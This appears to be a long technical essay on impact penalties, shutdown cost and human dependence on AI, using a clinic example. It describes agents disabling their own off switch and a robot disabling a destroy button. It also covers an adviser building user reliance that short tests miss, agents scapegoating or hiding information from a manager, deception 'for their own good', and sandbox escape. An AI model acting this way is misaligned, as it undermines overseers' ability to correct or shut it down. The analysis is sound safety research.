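where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already in y, γ if y is one step away, γ² if it is two steps away, and 0 if no route leads there. If γ is 1, delays don't matter and R is the best available chance of ever reaching y.

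An older penalty is 1 − R(s; s′), which measures how hard it is to get from the current state s back to the baseline state s′. It reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible action, so breaking a hundred vases costs the agent no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_x max(0, R(s′; x) − R(s; x)),

where |S| is the number of states. The agent maximizes its task reward minus λd.

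Suppose the clinic buys medicines from a local supplier and a national one, and each week its agent can cancel or sign one contract. The local supplier closes for good if it loses the clinic's business. The national supplier always takes old customers back through an online exchange. With γ at 0.9, the reachabilities are:

| State to reach | From both suppliers | From local only | From national only |
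|---|---|---|---|
| Both suppliers | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Local only | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| National only | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Penalty, with "both" as the baseline | 0 | (0.1 + 0.09)/4 = 0.0475 | (1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.475 |

Cancelling the local contract carries ten times the penalty of cancelling the national one, because the agent can never get the local supplier back.

### Three baselines

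In the supplier example, the baseline was to keep both contracts. Choosing a baseline is harder when the world changes without the agent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that an agent penalized for any change to its environment would also resist changes caused by nature or people. It suggested comparing the agent's effects with those of a very passive policy.

Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in small gridworlds. In *Sushi*, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal equally fast with or without knocking the dish off the belt. *Vase*, like the Offset grid in the AUP tests, rewards the agent for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. In *Box*, the agent must push a box permanently into a corner to take the shortest route to the goal, but a slightly longer route leaves the box movable.

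The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 runs. For each penalty, the researchers chose the weight that did best on a hidden score of how they wanted the agent to behave. Designers of real systems have no such score, so they might choose worse weights. With discounting, and with a penalty on losses only, relative reachability gave these results:

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box | Off switch |
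|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Inaction since the start | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Inaction for one step (*stepwise*) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not tested |

When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt to keep the person from eating it, because once the dish is eaten, the agent can't get back to a state where it is whole. At the clinic, this baseline would penalize the agent when a clerk retires or a supplier goes bankrupt for reasons unrelated to the agent. The agent would therefore have a reason to interfere, perhaps by hiding a job advertisement from a clerk who wanted to leave.

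The **inaction since the start** baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since its first step. It comes closest to the never-deployed value V_never, but the two can differ because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, an agent's presence can change its surroundings. For example, a clinic that has just bought an agent may lay off its clerks before the agent has done anything. Those layoffs would not count as a loss if the baseline were an idle agent, so a penalty on the fallback loss needs to use a clinic that never bought an agent as its baseline.

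This baseline also led to *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes the results of its own work. As in the AUP tests, the agent rescued the vase and then put it back on the belt to stop the penalties for saving it. The penalty counted only losses of reachability, but it treated "vase broken" as a state like any other, which took more steps to reach once the vase was saved. Without discounting, the agent stopped offsetting, because it could still break the vase later and so incurred no penalty for saving it.

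A penalty on the fallback loss avoids this offsetting because it compares how well people fare instead of which states they can reach. If the agent saves the local supplier from bankruptcy, V_off rises above V_never and max(0, V_never − V_off) stays at zero, so the agent gains nothing by letting the supplier fail afterwards.

The **stepwise inaction** baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized as soon as it makes a change, and only once, and it can't cancel the penalty by undoing the change later. With discounting, relative reachability passed all three of Sushi, Vase and Box only with this baseline. Without discounting, it also passed all three with the inaction baseline, if the penalty counted only losses.

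For shutdown cost, though, the stepwise baseline has a serious fault, because the damaged clinic becomes the new baseline. Suppose dropping the local supplier gives the agent an extra reward of 5 every week and lowers V_off by 40. With λ at 1 and γ at 0.9, the extra reward totals 50 after discounting and the agent receives the penalty of 40 only once, so it drops the supplier. If the baseline were a clinic that never had the agent, the penalty would be 40 every week and the agent would keep the supplier. The stepwise baseline also gives the agent no reason to repair the damage later, just as the agent on its way to the shops had no reason to close the front door.

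Damage that builds up in small steps can escape the penalty altogether. Suppose the manager will cut a clerk's post at the end of the year if the agent has handled the bookings on at least 200 days, and the agent handles them on all 250 working days. The penalty for one day's work depends on what the agent does afterwards in the simulation. If it does nothing, the whole penalty falls on the 200th day, because only that day's work decides whether the clerk keeps the post. Lindner and colleagues suggest letting the agent continue with its current policy instead, since some actions, such as a jump, make sense only if the agent can also plan the landing. But then skipping any one day still leaves 249, so the manager cuts the post either way and no day is penalized.

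Krakovna and colleagues mention another weakness of this baseline, which is that it barely penalizes further damage when doing nothing would already lead to disaster. A car on a winding road will crash if its driving agent does nothing, so the baseline wouldn't penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car. The same could happen at a clinic that can no longer manage without its agent.

### Gains, losses and the off switch

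The last column of the table shows results from the gridworld where an agent can disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents using relative reachability or AUP disabled the switch if the penalty counted only losses, but not if it counted all differences. This result fits Turner and colleagues' reason for counting gains in AUP. With the starting state as the baseline, the agents left the switch alone under either rule, probably because disabling it was irreversible.

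The result depends on how the environment represents shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues note that it didn't hold in another gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck but the run continues. They also warn that counting gains can discourage an agent from making desirable changes.

Like the penalty on goals that people pursue alone, a penalty on what people could reach after a shutdown should count only losses. It assumes that the shutdown works, so it does not protect the off switch. The designer would need a separate term to protect the switch, such as a penalty on gains in what the agent itself can reach.

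### Rewarding the agent for keeping later tasks possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from a reason to care about side effects: people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. If it has broken the vase, it can't put flowers in it. At each step of the current task, the agent therefore earns an extra reward of

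β(1 − γ) Σ_i F(i) E[γ^N_i].

F(i) is the chance that the next task is to reach state i, N_i is the number of steps the agent would need to get there, and β sets the weight given to later tasks. The factor 1 − γ is the chance that the current task ends at this step, and it is replaced by 1 once the task is over.

By itself, this reward leads the agent to take the sushi, since a later task might require it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary second agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, from the start. The real agent gets credit for a later task only when both agents have completed it, so γ^N_i becomes γ^max(N_i, N′_i), where N′_i is the number of steps the second agent needs. The agent then has no reason to preserve a task that would have become impossible under the baseline policy.

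In a world without chance events, this method gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. Suppose the clinic's agent cancels the national contract while the second agent keeps both suppliers. The four possible tasks are then worth 0.9, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.81, or 0.855 on average. Keeping both suppliers would give an average of 0.9025. The difference is 0.0475, which matches the penalty in the earlier table.

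Krakovna and colleagues prove that in such a world no policy earns more of the extra reward than the baseline policy, so the agent has no reason to interfere. Chance complicates this. If a visitor knocks over a vase 10% of the time, the agent shouldn't stop the visitor in those cases, and shouldn't break the vase itself in the other 90%. To get both right, it would have to compare the effects of its actions with what would have happened on that occasion if it had not acted, and it is unclear how anyone could find that out outside a simulation.

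The experiments used Sushi, Box, a different Vase world where the vase stands on the shortest path, and two puzzles where boxes block the way to coins. The researchers set β as high as they could without stopping the agent from doing its task. The table gives the average number of times per run that the agent interfered with the sushi or caused a side effect:

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
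|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding the agent for being able to return to the start failed whenever the task required something irreversible, such as collecting a coin. The agent then lost that reward whatever it did, so it had no reason to be careful with the boxes. The neural network made the method practical for the largest puzzle but prevented only about two thirds of the side effects there.

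Krakovna and colleagues, who devised the front-door example, run the baseline policy from the start of the task, because the stepwise version gives the agent no reason to close the door. This brings back offsetting, which they try to prevent by rewarding the agent for every step on which the task remains done, for example with 1 for each step with an intact vase. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a new reason to prevent shutdown, since it keeps earning reward after the job is finished. They add that many tasks have no clear finished state, and that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also lead the agent to ignore the harmful side effects of the finished state.

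### Who has to be able to reach the states

In all these methods, the agent itself has to reach the states. Heitzig and Potham criticize both relative reachability and AUP for measuring, from the agent's own point of view, what its actions rule out.

In the supplier example, suppose only the agent has an account on the national supplier's exchange. While the agent runs, cancelling the national contract carries a penalty of 0.0475, because the agent could sign a new contract a week later. After a shutdown, the staff couldn't sign one, so the cancellation would be as permanent for them as losing the local supplier. They couldn't reach either of the states that include the national supplier, and the same formula gives (1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.475.

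Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a scale for rating the tools that AI agents use, which takes into account who can undo an action. An action counts as exactly reversible only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, a named party can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. When one of the researchers rated 148 tools with an AI's help, only 75 of the ratings matched the existing draft, partly because of different assumptions about who could carry out the recovery. For a penalty on shutdown cost, the named party should be the people who remain after the agent is shut down.

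Sometimes even the agent can't reverse what it has done. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an agent that was trying out a booking system and removed a stranger from a waiting list. When asked to undo this, it reported that it couldn't restore the person's place. Ordinary relative reachability would register this kind of loss, but it understates changes that the agent can reverse and people can't.

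Several researchers have measured what other agents can reach. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) describes a helper that tries to increase the number of states another agent can reach. Heitzig and Potham's robot does something similar for people's goals. Both measures assume that the helper remains available, so a clinic that could do everything with its agent's help would score well even if it could do nothing without that help.

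Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, come closer to measuring the fallback value. In their basic model, the agent finishes its work first and others act afterwards. When it finishes in state s′, it receives an extra reward of

γα Σ_V P(V) min(V(s′), V(s₀)).

V(s) is how well others can expect to do from state s, P(V) is the probability that V describes them correctly, and α sets how much weight the agent gives to their outcomes. Because of the minimum, the agent gains nothing by leaving others better off than in the starting state s₀, but it is penalized for leaving them worse off.

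Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that such an agent may avoid finishing to delay a bad final reward. They prove, for a simpler version of the extra reward, that the agent will finish if it can, provided that it loses reward at every step and doesn't discount future reward. The clinic's agent earns reward for as long as it runs, so this proof doesn't cover it. A penalty applied only at shutdown would give the agent another reason to avoid shutdown, so the designer should instead apply the penalty at every step, as if the overseer were switching the agent off at that moment.

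### Reachability after shutdown

Let M(s; g) be the number of days people would need to get from state s to goal g if the agent, and any other agents it had created, were off. The reachability of g after shutdown is then

R_off(s; g) = E[γ^M(s; g)].

The original definition assumes the best possible policy, but M should reflect what people would actually manage. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) takes this approach, counting the goals people can reach given their information, their cognitive abilities and how others behave.

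The penalty adds up the losses, with a weight w_g for each goal:

Σ_g w_g max(0, R_off(s_never; g) − R_off(s; g)),

where s_never is the state of a clinic that never had the agent. The goals that people pursue alone, added to AUP in the same way, missed any loss that had already happened because the comparison began from the present. This version keeps counting such a loss until someone repairs it.

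Suppose the clerks have left, only the agent can read the records, and the agent has cancelled the national contract. The staff now have their own account on the exchange, but would need two weeks to sign a contract, compared with one for the agent. A clinic that never had the agent would have all three resources already, so each has a reachability of 1 in the baseline. With γ at 0.99 per day, the losses are:

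| Goal | Time needed, agent running | Loss | Time needed, people after shutdown | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained clerks at their desks | 90 days | 0.60 | 90 days | 0.60 |
| Records that staff can read | 1 day | 0.01 | Never | 1.00 |
| A contract with the national supplier | 7 days | 0.07 | 14 days | 0.13 |

The two measures agree on the clerks, because the agent can't train new ones faster than people can. They differ most on the records, which are the clinic's greatest problem after a shutdown. Giving the staff their own account reduces the loss on the supplier from 1 to 0.13, so an agent with this penalty would have a reason to set one up before cancelling the contract.

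Discounting accounts for the time needed to reach a state but not for the other resources needed. Krakovna and colleagues note that a state can be one step away and still be very expensive to reach. For example, if the clinic could replace its clerks within a week, but only by paying three times the usual salary, the formula would show almost no loss.

### Which states matter

The original form of relative reachability gives every state the same weight, including states that nobody wants. In the supplier example, an agent would receive a penalty for making it impossible for the clinic to end up with neither supplier.

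Equal weights also make the penalty depend on how finely the designer describes the world. Suppose the clinic's waiting room has a lamp with 1,000 colours. Combined with the four supplier states, this gives 4,000 states. If the lamp gets stuck on one colour, 99.9% of them become unreachable, so the undiscounted penalty is 0.999. Losing the local supplier makes only half the states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5.

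Another problem is that each additional permanent loss adds less to the penalty. Suppose the clinic can permanently lose its staff, its records or its suppliers, which gives eight possible combinations of what it has kept and lost. The first loss makes half of these combinations unreachable, the second raises the unreachable share to three quarters, and the third raises it to seven eighths. The third loss therefore adds only 0.125 to the penalty, though it may be the one that forces the clinic to close.

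Simply counting how many options people have left can miss the loss of a particular option. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent could break a vase and replace it with something else, and the number of reachable states would stay the same. Heitzig and Potham's measure of a person's power would miss such a loss too, because it doesn't distinguish between goals that are equally easy to reach. By that measure, a clinic that lost the ability to treat children but gained an equally reliable ability to print brochures would have just as much power as before.

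The goals should also describe useful conditions rather than exact past states. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased what someone else had added since. A clinic that shuts down its agent after five years wants readable records that cover those five years.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting each state by how much it matters and learning the weights from human feedback. In the future-task method, the chances F(i) serve as the weights. A clinic could estimate them from how often its staff have needed to do each task. Staff look up allergies many times a day, for example, but rarely need ten-year-old invoices. However, frequency is a poor guide to importance. A clinic may only once have to trace every patient who received a contaminated batch of medicine, and weights based on frequency alone would barely protect its ability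 to do so.

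## Dependence that grows through use

Suppose the clinic's agent never deletes a record or cancels a contract. It answers questions about patients' medicines, usually correctly, and the clerks gradually stop looking things up themselves. After a year, the clinic would struggle to work without it. Each answer changes very little, so a penalty with a stepwise baseline would stay close to zero throughout.

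### A model of growing reliance

In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Adam Oberman models an AI that can only give advice. The central quantity is ε, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round, the person does what the adviser recommends with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The next round's share is

ε′ = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

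Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η is how strongly the adviser's message builds it. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η, while a plain answer can have an η of 0. The factor 1 − ε slows the growth as the share approaches 1.

Oberman's smallest example has a person who chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy alternative worth 0, and who would always choose the hard task if left alone. At the clinic, this could be a clerk who either checks a prescription against the full record or skips the check. If every message has an η of 0.1 and δ is 0.05, reliance grows like this:

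| After round | Share that follows the advice, ε | Guaranteed value per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.95 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.100 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.95 × 0.100 + 0.1 × 0.900 = 0.185 | 0.815 |
| 3 | 0.95 × 0.185 + 0.1 × 0.815 = 0.257 | 0.743 |
| Long run | 0.1/(0.1 + 0.05) = 0.667 | 0.333 |

If the adviser switched to plain answers after round 3, ε would shrink by 5% a round, to 0.244 and then 0.232.

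The *guaranteed value* is the most the clerk can be sure of getting, whatever the adviser says. Oberman calculates it by holding ε fixed, letting the clerk choose the best plan that ignores the advice, and assuming the worst possible messages. The worst message here is always "skip the check", so the clerk can count on 1 − ε. Oberman proves that a higher ε never raises the guaranteed value, whatever the person cares about, as long as the adviser can recommend anything the person could do.

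The guarantee falls even if the advice is good. If the adviser always recommends the check, the clerk checks every prescription, but after round 3 the clerk is guaranteed only 0.743 because the adviser could start recommending something else. Oberman takes this standard from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone can interfere with them at will, even if nobody does.

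The *disempowerment index* also takes account of how the adviser actually behaves. It is the value the person could have secured alone at the start, minus the value they can now expect with the adviser running. Oberman shows that it always equals

displacement + lost guarantee − credit for good advice.

Displacement is what the person has lost because the adviser has already steered the world into a worse state. It is 0 for the clerk, since nothing at the clinic has permanently changed. After round 3, the lost guarantee is 0.257 per round. An adviser that always recommends skipping the check gets a credit of 0, so its index is 0.257. One that always recommends doing the check gets a credit of 0.257, so its index is 0.

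### When building reliance pays

The adviser in the model is rewarded with the user's approval. A plain, helpful answer earns the most approval at once. A message that builds reliance earns c less, but it raises ε, and each unit of ε adds α to the approval in every later round, because users who already defer to the adviser question its answers less. Building reliance is therefore an investment, and it pays only if the adviser's discount factor γ is above

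γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

With α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and no fading, γ* is about 0.909. An adviser with γ = 0.9 always gives plain answers. With γ = 0.95, its best policy is to build reliance for 64 rounds and stop when ε is about 0.47. With γ = 0.99, it is best to continue until ε reaches about 0.90.

The length of the relationship matters in the same way. Suppose γ is 0.95 and each session ends after a fixed number of rounds, when ε returns to 0. A reliance-building message in the first round costs 0.1 and adds 0.01 to the approval in every later round of the session. The discounted gains are:

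- in 15 rounds, 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) = 0.097
- in 16 rounds, 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁵) = 0.102

The best adviser therefore never builds reliance in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round ones. Its reward is the same in both, so a developer who tested it only in short sessions could wrongly conclude that it wouldn't build reliance in long ones either.

Inspecting messages one at a time doesn't help either. A message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person was about to do, so a penalty on changes in behaviour would be zero. Oberman also considers a rule that no message may shift behaviour by more than the current ε. Every message passes, because ε is defined as the most that a message can shift behaviour, and the adviser can keep raising ε.

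### Capping influence and resetting memory

One safeguard in the model is a cap on ε that the adviser can't raise. If the cap is ε̄, the guaranteed value can fall by at most ε̄/(1 − γ)² in total. With a cap of 0.05 and γ at 0.9, that limit is still 5, half of the largest possible total of 10. The adviser also still has a reason to build reliance up to the cap.

A cap can't undo earlier steering. In another of Oberman's examples, the world starts in a good state, and one piece of advice, if followed, moves it permanently to a bad one. At the clinic, this might be advice to drop the local supplier, which then closes. If the agent repeats the advice every week and the owner has a 5% chance of following it each time, the chance that the clinic still has its supplier after 60 weeks is 0.95⁶⁰, or less than 5%.

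The other safeguard is a reset that wipes the adviser's memory at regular intervals. If sessions are short enough, as in the 15-round example, the adviser no longer benefits from building reliance. However, a reset can't bring back the supplier, and it doesn't limit how much influence the adviser could gain within a session. With an η of 0.1, ε could rise from 0 to 0.77 in 15 rounds. It could rise further if the user still trusted the adviser after the reset, which is likely because the user would remember the earlier sessions.

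Both safeguards make the adviser less useful, as Oberman acknowledges. The cap restricts good advice along with bad, and an agent that has to keep patient records for five years can't forget everything after 15 questions. Oberman also points out that the people who enforce the cap may themselves be using the adviser.

### Influence and lost skill

A large ε doesn't by itself make an agent costly to shut down. In the clerk's example, V_off is 1 per round however high ε has risen, because without the adviser the clerk goes back to checking every prescription. If ε is 0.667 and the advice is always bad, V_on is 0.333. The shutdown cost is then −0.667, so the clerk would be better off without the adviser.

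If the starting value is used as V_never, the index is V_never − V_on, the negative of the agent's benefit. Only the displacement part of the index is a fallback loss. High influence mainly threatens the overseer's vigilance, since a clerk who follows the adviser on two decisions out of three may also follow its advice on whether to keep it.

V_off stays at 1 because Oberman assumes that people's unaided skill never fades. The experiment with people who lost access to an AI suggests that real skill can fade, perhaps within minutes. Oberman leaves this decay out but notes that it would lower what people can achieve alone, even if the adviser had no incentive to cause it.

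A simple way to add it is to let k be the clerk's unaided skill, with 1 meaning fully in practice, and to update it every week:

k′ = k − aεk + b(1 − ε)(1 − k).

The term aεk is the skill that fades while the clerk follows advice, and the last term is the skill that returns through unaided work. If ε stays at 0.8, with a = 0.01 and b = 0.04, the clerk loses less than 1% of their skill in the first week, but k falls to about 0.72 after a year and eventually settles at 0.5.

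If the clinic shuts the agent down after that first year, ε drops to 0 and the remaining gap of 0.28 shrinks by 4% a week, so half of it is left after 17 weeks. Over the whole recovery, the clinic loses about seven weeks of one clerk's work. This is the fallback loss, and a penalty should be based on it instead of on ε. Two agents with the same influence can have very different fallback losses if one of them has the clerks do some of the work unaided.

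A memory reset would bring ε down at once but leave k at 0.72. A cap on ε might help more. With these numbers, a cap of 0.2 would keep k above 0.94, because the clerk would get enough practice. But if b were 0, so that lost skill never came back, k would drift towards 0 under any cap that let the clerk follow some advice. Oberman expects neither safeguard to limit this kind of loss.

### Power that lasts only while the agent runs

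Heitzig and Potham measure what people are able to achieve instead of how far they follow advice. For each goal g that a person might have, C_g is the probability that they attain it, discounted for delay. The person's power, in bits, is

log₂ Σ_g C_g^ζ,

where the exponent ζ is above 1 and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. A person who can bring about any one of eight outcomes for certain has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The exponent favours reliability. With ζ at 2, two certain options are worth 1 bit, but two goals that each come about half the time, whatever the person does, are worth log₂(0.25 + 0.25) = −1 bit. The robot doesn't need to know which goals people actually have.

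However, C_g includes everything the robot does to help, so the robot considers what people would have without it only to the extent that it expects to stop.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, shows how such dependence can lead a robot to disable its own off switch. In its version of the pause-button example, the robot can also disable a button that destroys it. The person's power, measured as the sum Σ_g C_g^ζ before taking the logarithm, is 100 with the robot's help and x without it. If the robot expects the person to press the destroy button in 1% of steps, it always disables the button, no matter how close x is to 100. If it expects this in 0.1% of steps, it leaves the button enabled only when x is at least about 92. The robot can't change x in this example, so it can protect the person from the loss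 only by disabling the button.

Cases B and C from the clinic test whether such a robot would take into account how well people manage without it. In B the clerks are slightly out of practice, and in C the agent has taught them better methods. Suppose there are 16 tasks the staff might need to do. With the agent, they are certain to succeed at any of them in both cases. Without it, they would succeed 78% of the time in B and 95% in C.

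The table treats the staff as one person and ignores delays. With the simplest choice of the remaining parameters, the robot's reward at each step is −1/Σ_g C_g², and γ is 0.99.

| Case | Power with the agent | Power after shutdown | Robot's total if it never stops | Total with a 2% chance of stopping at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: clerks out of practice | 4 bits | 3.28 bits | −6.25 | −8.92 |
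| C: clerks taught | 4 bits | 3.85 bits | −6.25 | −6.70 |

A robot that expects to run forever is indifferent between B and C. Heitzig and Potham think their robot would probably teach people useful skills, but in this example it gains nothing by teaching the clerks, because they can already do everything with its help.

Their proposed correction, a fixed chance at every step that the robot stops working, does make it prefer C. They recommend a chance greater than 1 − γ, which is 1% here, so the table uses 2%. Because the chance is fixed, the robot can't reduce it by persuading the owner to keep it running. They also suggest adding a chance that the robot becomes corrupted, after which human power counts against its objective instead of towards it. A robot planning for that would have a reason to keep some clerks who could notice and undo what it did once corrupted.

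### When people make the choice themselves

So far the clerks have kept their jobs. Suppose instead that the agent works so well that the manager dismisses them to save their wages, and V_off falls by 30. The agent caused this in the sense that it wouldn't have happened otherwise, but the manager made the decision.

This problem is known from research on impact measures. If the penalty includes the 30, the agent has a reason to stop the manager, perhaps by hiding how much time it saves. Researchers call such an agent *clingy*, because it tries to prevent other people's effects on the world as well as its own. If the penalty leaves the 30 out, the agent can avoid any penalty by *scapegoating*, which here means sending the manager a one-sided report that recommends the dismissals, so that the manager is the one who signs the letters.

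An agent responsible for how people fare may also deceive them for their own good. In an example from *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, two people each decide whether to cooperate. If they correctly predict each other's choice, one is certain to reach their goal, while the other has a one-in-three chance. If the robot makes each of them wrongly expect the other not to cooperate, both cooperate, and each has a three-in-four chance. The robot prefers to mislead them. For similar reasons, an agent penalized for dismissals might exaggerate its error rate so that the manager keeps the clerks.

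Designers could try to penalize this control directly, but *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* points out that it is hard to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the agent a strong incentive to offset its own results. The post also considers penalizing every departure, at each moment, from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This would tie people to one particular history. The clinic would have to keep the clerks, suppliers and opening hours it would have had without the agent, which defeats much of the point of buying the agent.

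A narrower comparison might work better. The designer could describe a *plain-service* agent that does the same work equally well and answers questions about staffing truthfully, but doesn't try to influence the decision. The penalty for the dismissals would then be

30 × max(0, P(dismissal with this agent) − P(dismissal with plain service)).

If the manager has a 40% chance of dismissing the clerks under plain service and a 90% chance after reading the one-sided report, the penalty for sending the report is 15. Hiding the time savings might lower the chance to 10%, but the agent would gain nothing because the penalty is already zero at 40%. This removes the agent's reasons both to push for dismissals and to prevent them.

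The rule needs a good model of the manager, and it is hard to apply to an agent whose job is to advise on staffing. It also leaves an expected loss of 0.4 × 30 = 12 that no penalty covers. This loss comes from the clinic's decisions to buy a good agent and rely on it, so the clinic has to deal with it, for example by keeping two clerks on staff and having them work without the agent one day a week.

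Some dependence develops outside the clinic. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that competition pushes firms to hand work and decisions to AI, because firms that insist on strict human oversight fall behind. It also describes *anticipatory disinvestment*, in which firms and individuals stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over. A college that trains clerks might close for this reason before the clinic has bought an agent. V_off and V_never would then both fall, and the agent's fallback loss would stay at zero.

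The same problem arises if many agents cause the closure together. Suppose 1,000 clinics use agents and stop hiring clerks, and the college closes if fewer than 200 clinics are hiring. Removing any one agent would not keep the college open, so a penalty based on each agent's own effect would be zero for all 1,000. A regulator or professional body would have to keep the college open, since no single agent's objective can account for the loss.

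### Consent to dependence

The manager may have understood exactly what the clinic was giving up. People often accept dependence knowingly. A patient may depend completely on a pacemaker and be glad to have it. An agent that always tried to prevent dependence would override such choices.

The human-power approach gives consent very little weight. In another example from *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, a robot can offer someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. If the person has a power of 100 and γ is 0.99, the robot offers the pill only if their chance of taking it at any given step is below about one in a million. The more someone wants the pill, the less likely the robot is to offer it. That is reasonable for a coma, but the same rule would be overbearing towards a clinic owner who no longer wants to employ clerks.

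But consent isn't always informed or independent. The owner needs an estimate of how V_off would change, and the agent may be its main source. An owner who follows the agent's advice on most decisions may also follow it on this one. The clinic should decide early, before reliance has grown, or get the estimate from someone who doesn't use the agent. Asking the owner to confirm helps less. Heitzig and Potham calculate that their robot would ask for one confirmation from a very patient person who gives the wrong order 10% of the time. This catches slips, but a misinformed owner would say yes again.

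The owner's consent also has limits. The owner can accept a risk to the clinic's profits, but the patients who would suffer if nobody could check their prescriptions haven't agreed to anything. An owner who accepts some dependence in the first year also hasn't agreed to the amount there is in the fifth. Oberman observes that people don't feel growing reliance as a loss, so the owner might never think to reconsider.

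These limits suggest that the designer can leave a loss out of the agent's penalty if it results from an informed choice by the people affected. The estimate of V_off should still include the loss, because an overseer considering a shutdown needs to know what the clinic could fall back on, regardless of who chose to give up its other options.

### An agent that wants to be switched off

People can come to depend on an AI agent even when it has every reason to avoid this. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving an AI the main goal of being shut down. The AI works in a closed computing environment, or *sandbox*, that is deliberately weak and has an off switch just outside. Any ability that would make the AI dangerous should also let it escape and press the switch. Until it can do that, its next-best goal is to be helpful. Such an AI wouldn't try to become indispensable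 in order to stay on, but people could still come to depend on its help.

Conitzer nevertheless describes how this could go wrong. The AI fails to escape for a long time and helps with many things, and people come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival. Then it finds a way out and switches itself off. Everyone bears the shutdown cost at once, although nobody ordered a shutdown or weighed V_on against V_off.

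Conitzer suggests designing the escape routes as puzzles that the AI will either solve immediately or never solve, so that it leaves before anyone relies on it or not at all. People could also go back to an earlier, less capable AI, if the damage came slowly enough. But if the AI escaped because of a change in the world, such as a widely publicized discovery, the earlier AI might now be able to escape too, and would then be no better a substitute than a rival product with the same flaw. A clinic that relied on an AI that might leave without notice would need clerks who stayed in practice from the first week.

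## Measuring the cost in practice

The clinic examples use invented values for V_on, V_off and V_never, but the designer of a real penalty has to estimate them. While the agent is running, the clinic can observe only V_on. It has to infer how people would fare after a shutdown (V_off) or if they had never used the agent (V_never).

Nobody appears to have measured all three values for a single agent. However, bans, outages and experiments have taken AI away from people who were using it, and economists have asked people how much they would want to be paid to give it up.

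### Why an outage doesn't reveal the fallback loss

Comparing people who lose an AI in an outage with similar people who keep it gives V_on − V_off for as long as the outage lasts. Suppose an outage lowers the clinic's welfare from 130 to 60. In case A, where the clerks had left and only the agent could read the records, 30 of the 70-point drop is the agent's benefit and 40 is the fallback loss. A clinic that would have been at 60 without ever having the agent would show the same drop, but all 70 points would be the agent's benefit. To tell the two clinics apart, researchers need a comparison group that never adopted the agent.

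People also expect an outage to end, so they can put off difficult work until the AI is back. This makes the loss look smaller than it would be in a permanent shutdown. But they have no time to hire staff or find a substitute, which makes the loss look larger.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

In April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. The ban let researchers study programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing website that publicly records who changed what and when.

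Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and the first four after it began. Overall, the ban had no significant effect on Italian users' output, but their chance of closing an *issue*, such as a reported bug, on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, from an average of 1.4%. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban.

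Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT until four weeks after it. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced Italian users' code output by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. They also found that less experienced users' output depended most on ChatGPT.

The different time spans may explain part of the disagreement. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days is too short, because software goes through repeated rounds of design, coding and testing. A shutdown cost measured over four days could therefore be zero or negative for a system that people would miss within a month.

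Neither study measured the loss of all AI. Italians could still use tools such as GitHub Copilot, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in the use of software that can bypass the ban by hiding a person's location. Bonabi and colleagues checked for such workarounds and concluded that they made little difference to the results. ChatGPT was also only about four months old, so few people had been using it long enough to lose skills or dismiss staff because of it. The estimates therefore probably include very little fallback loss.

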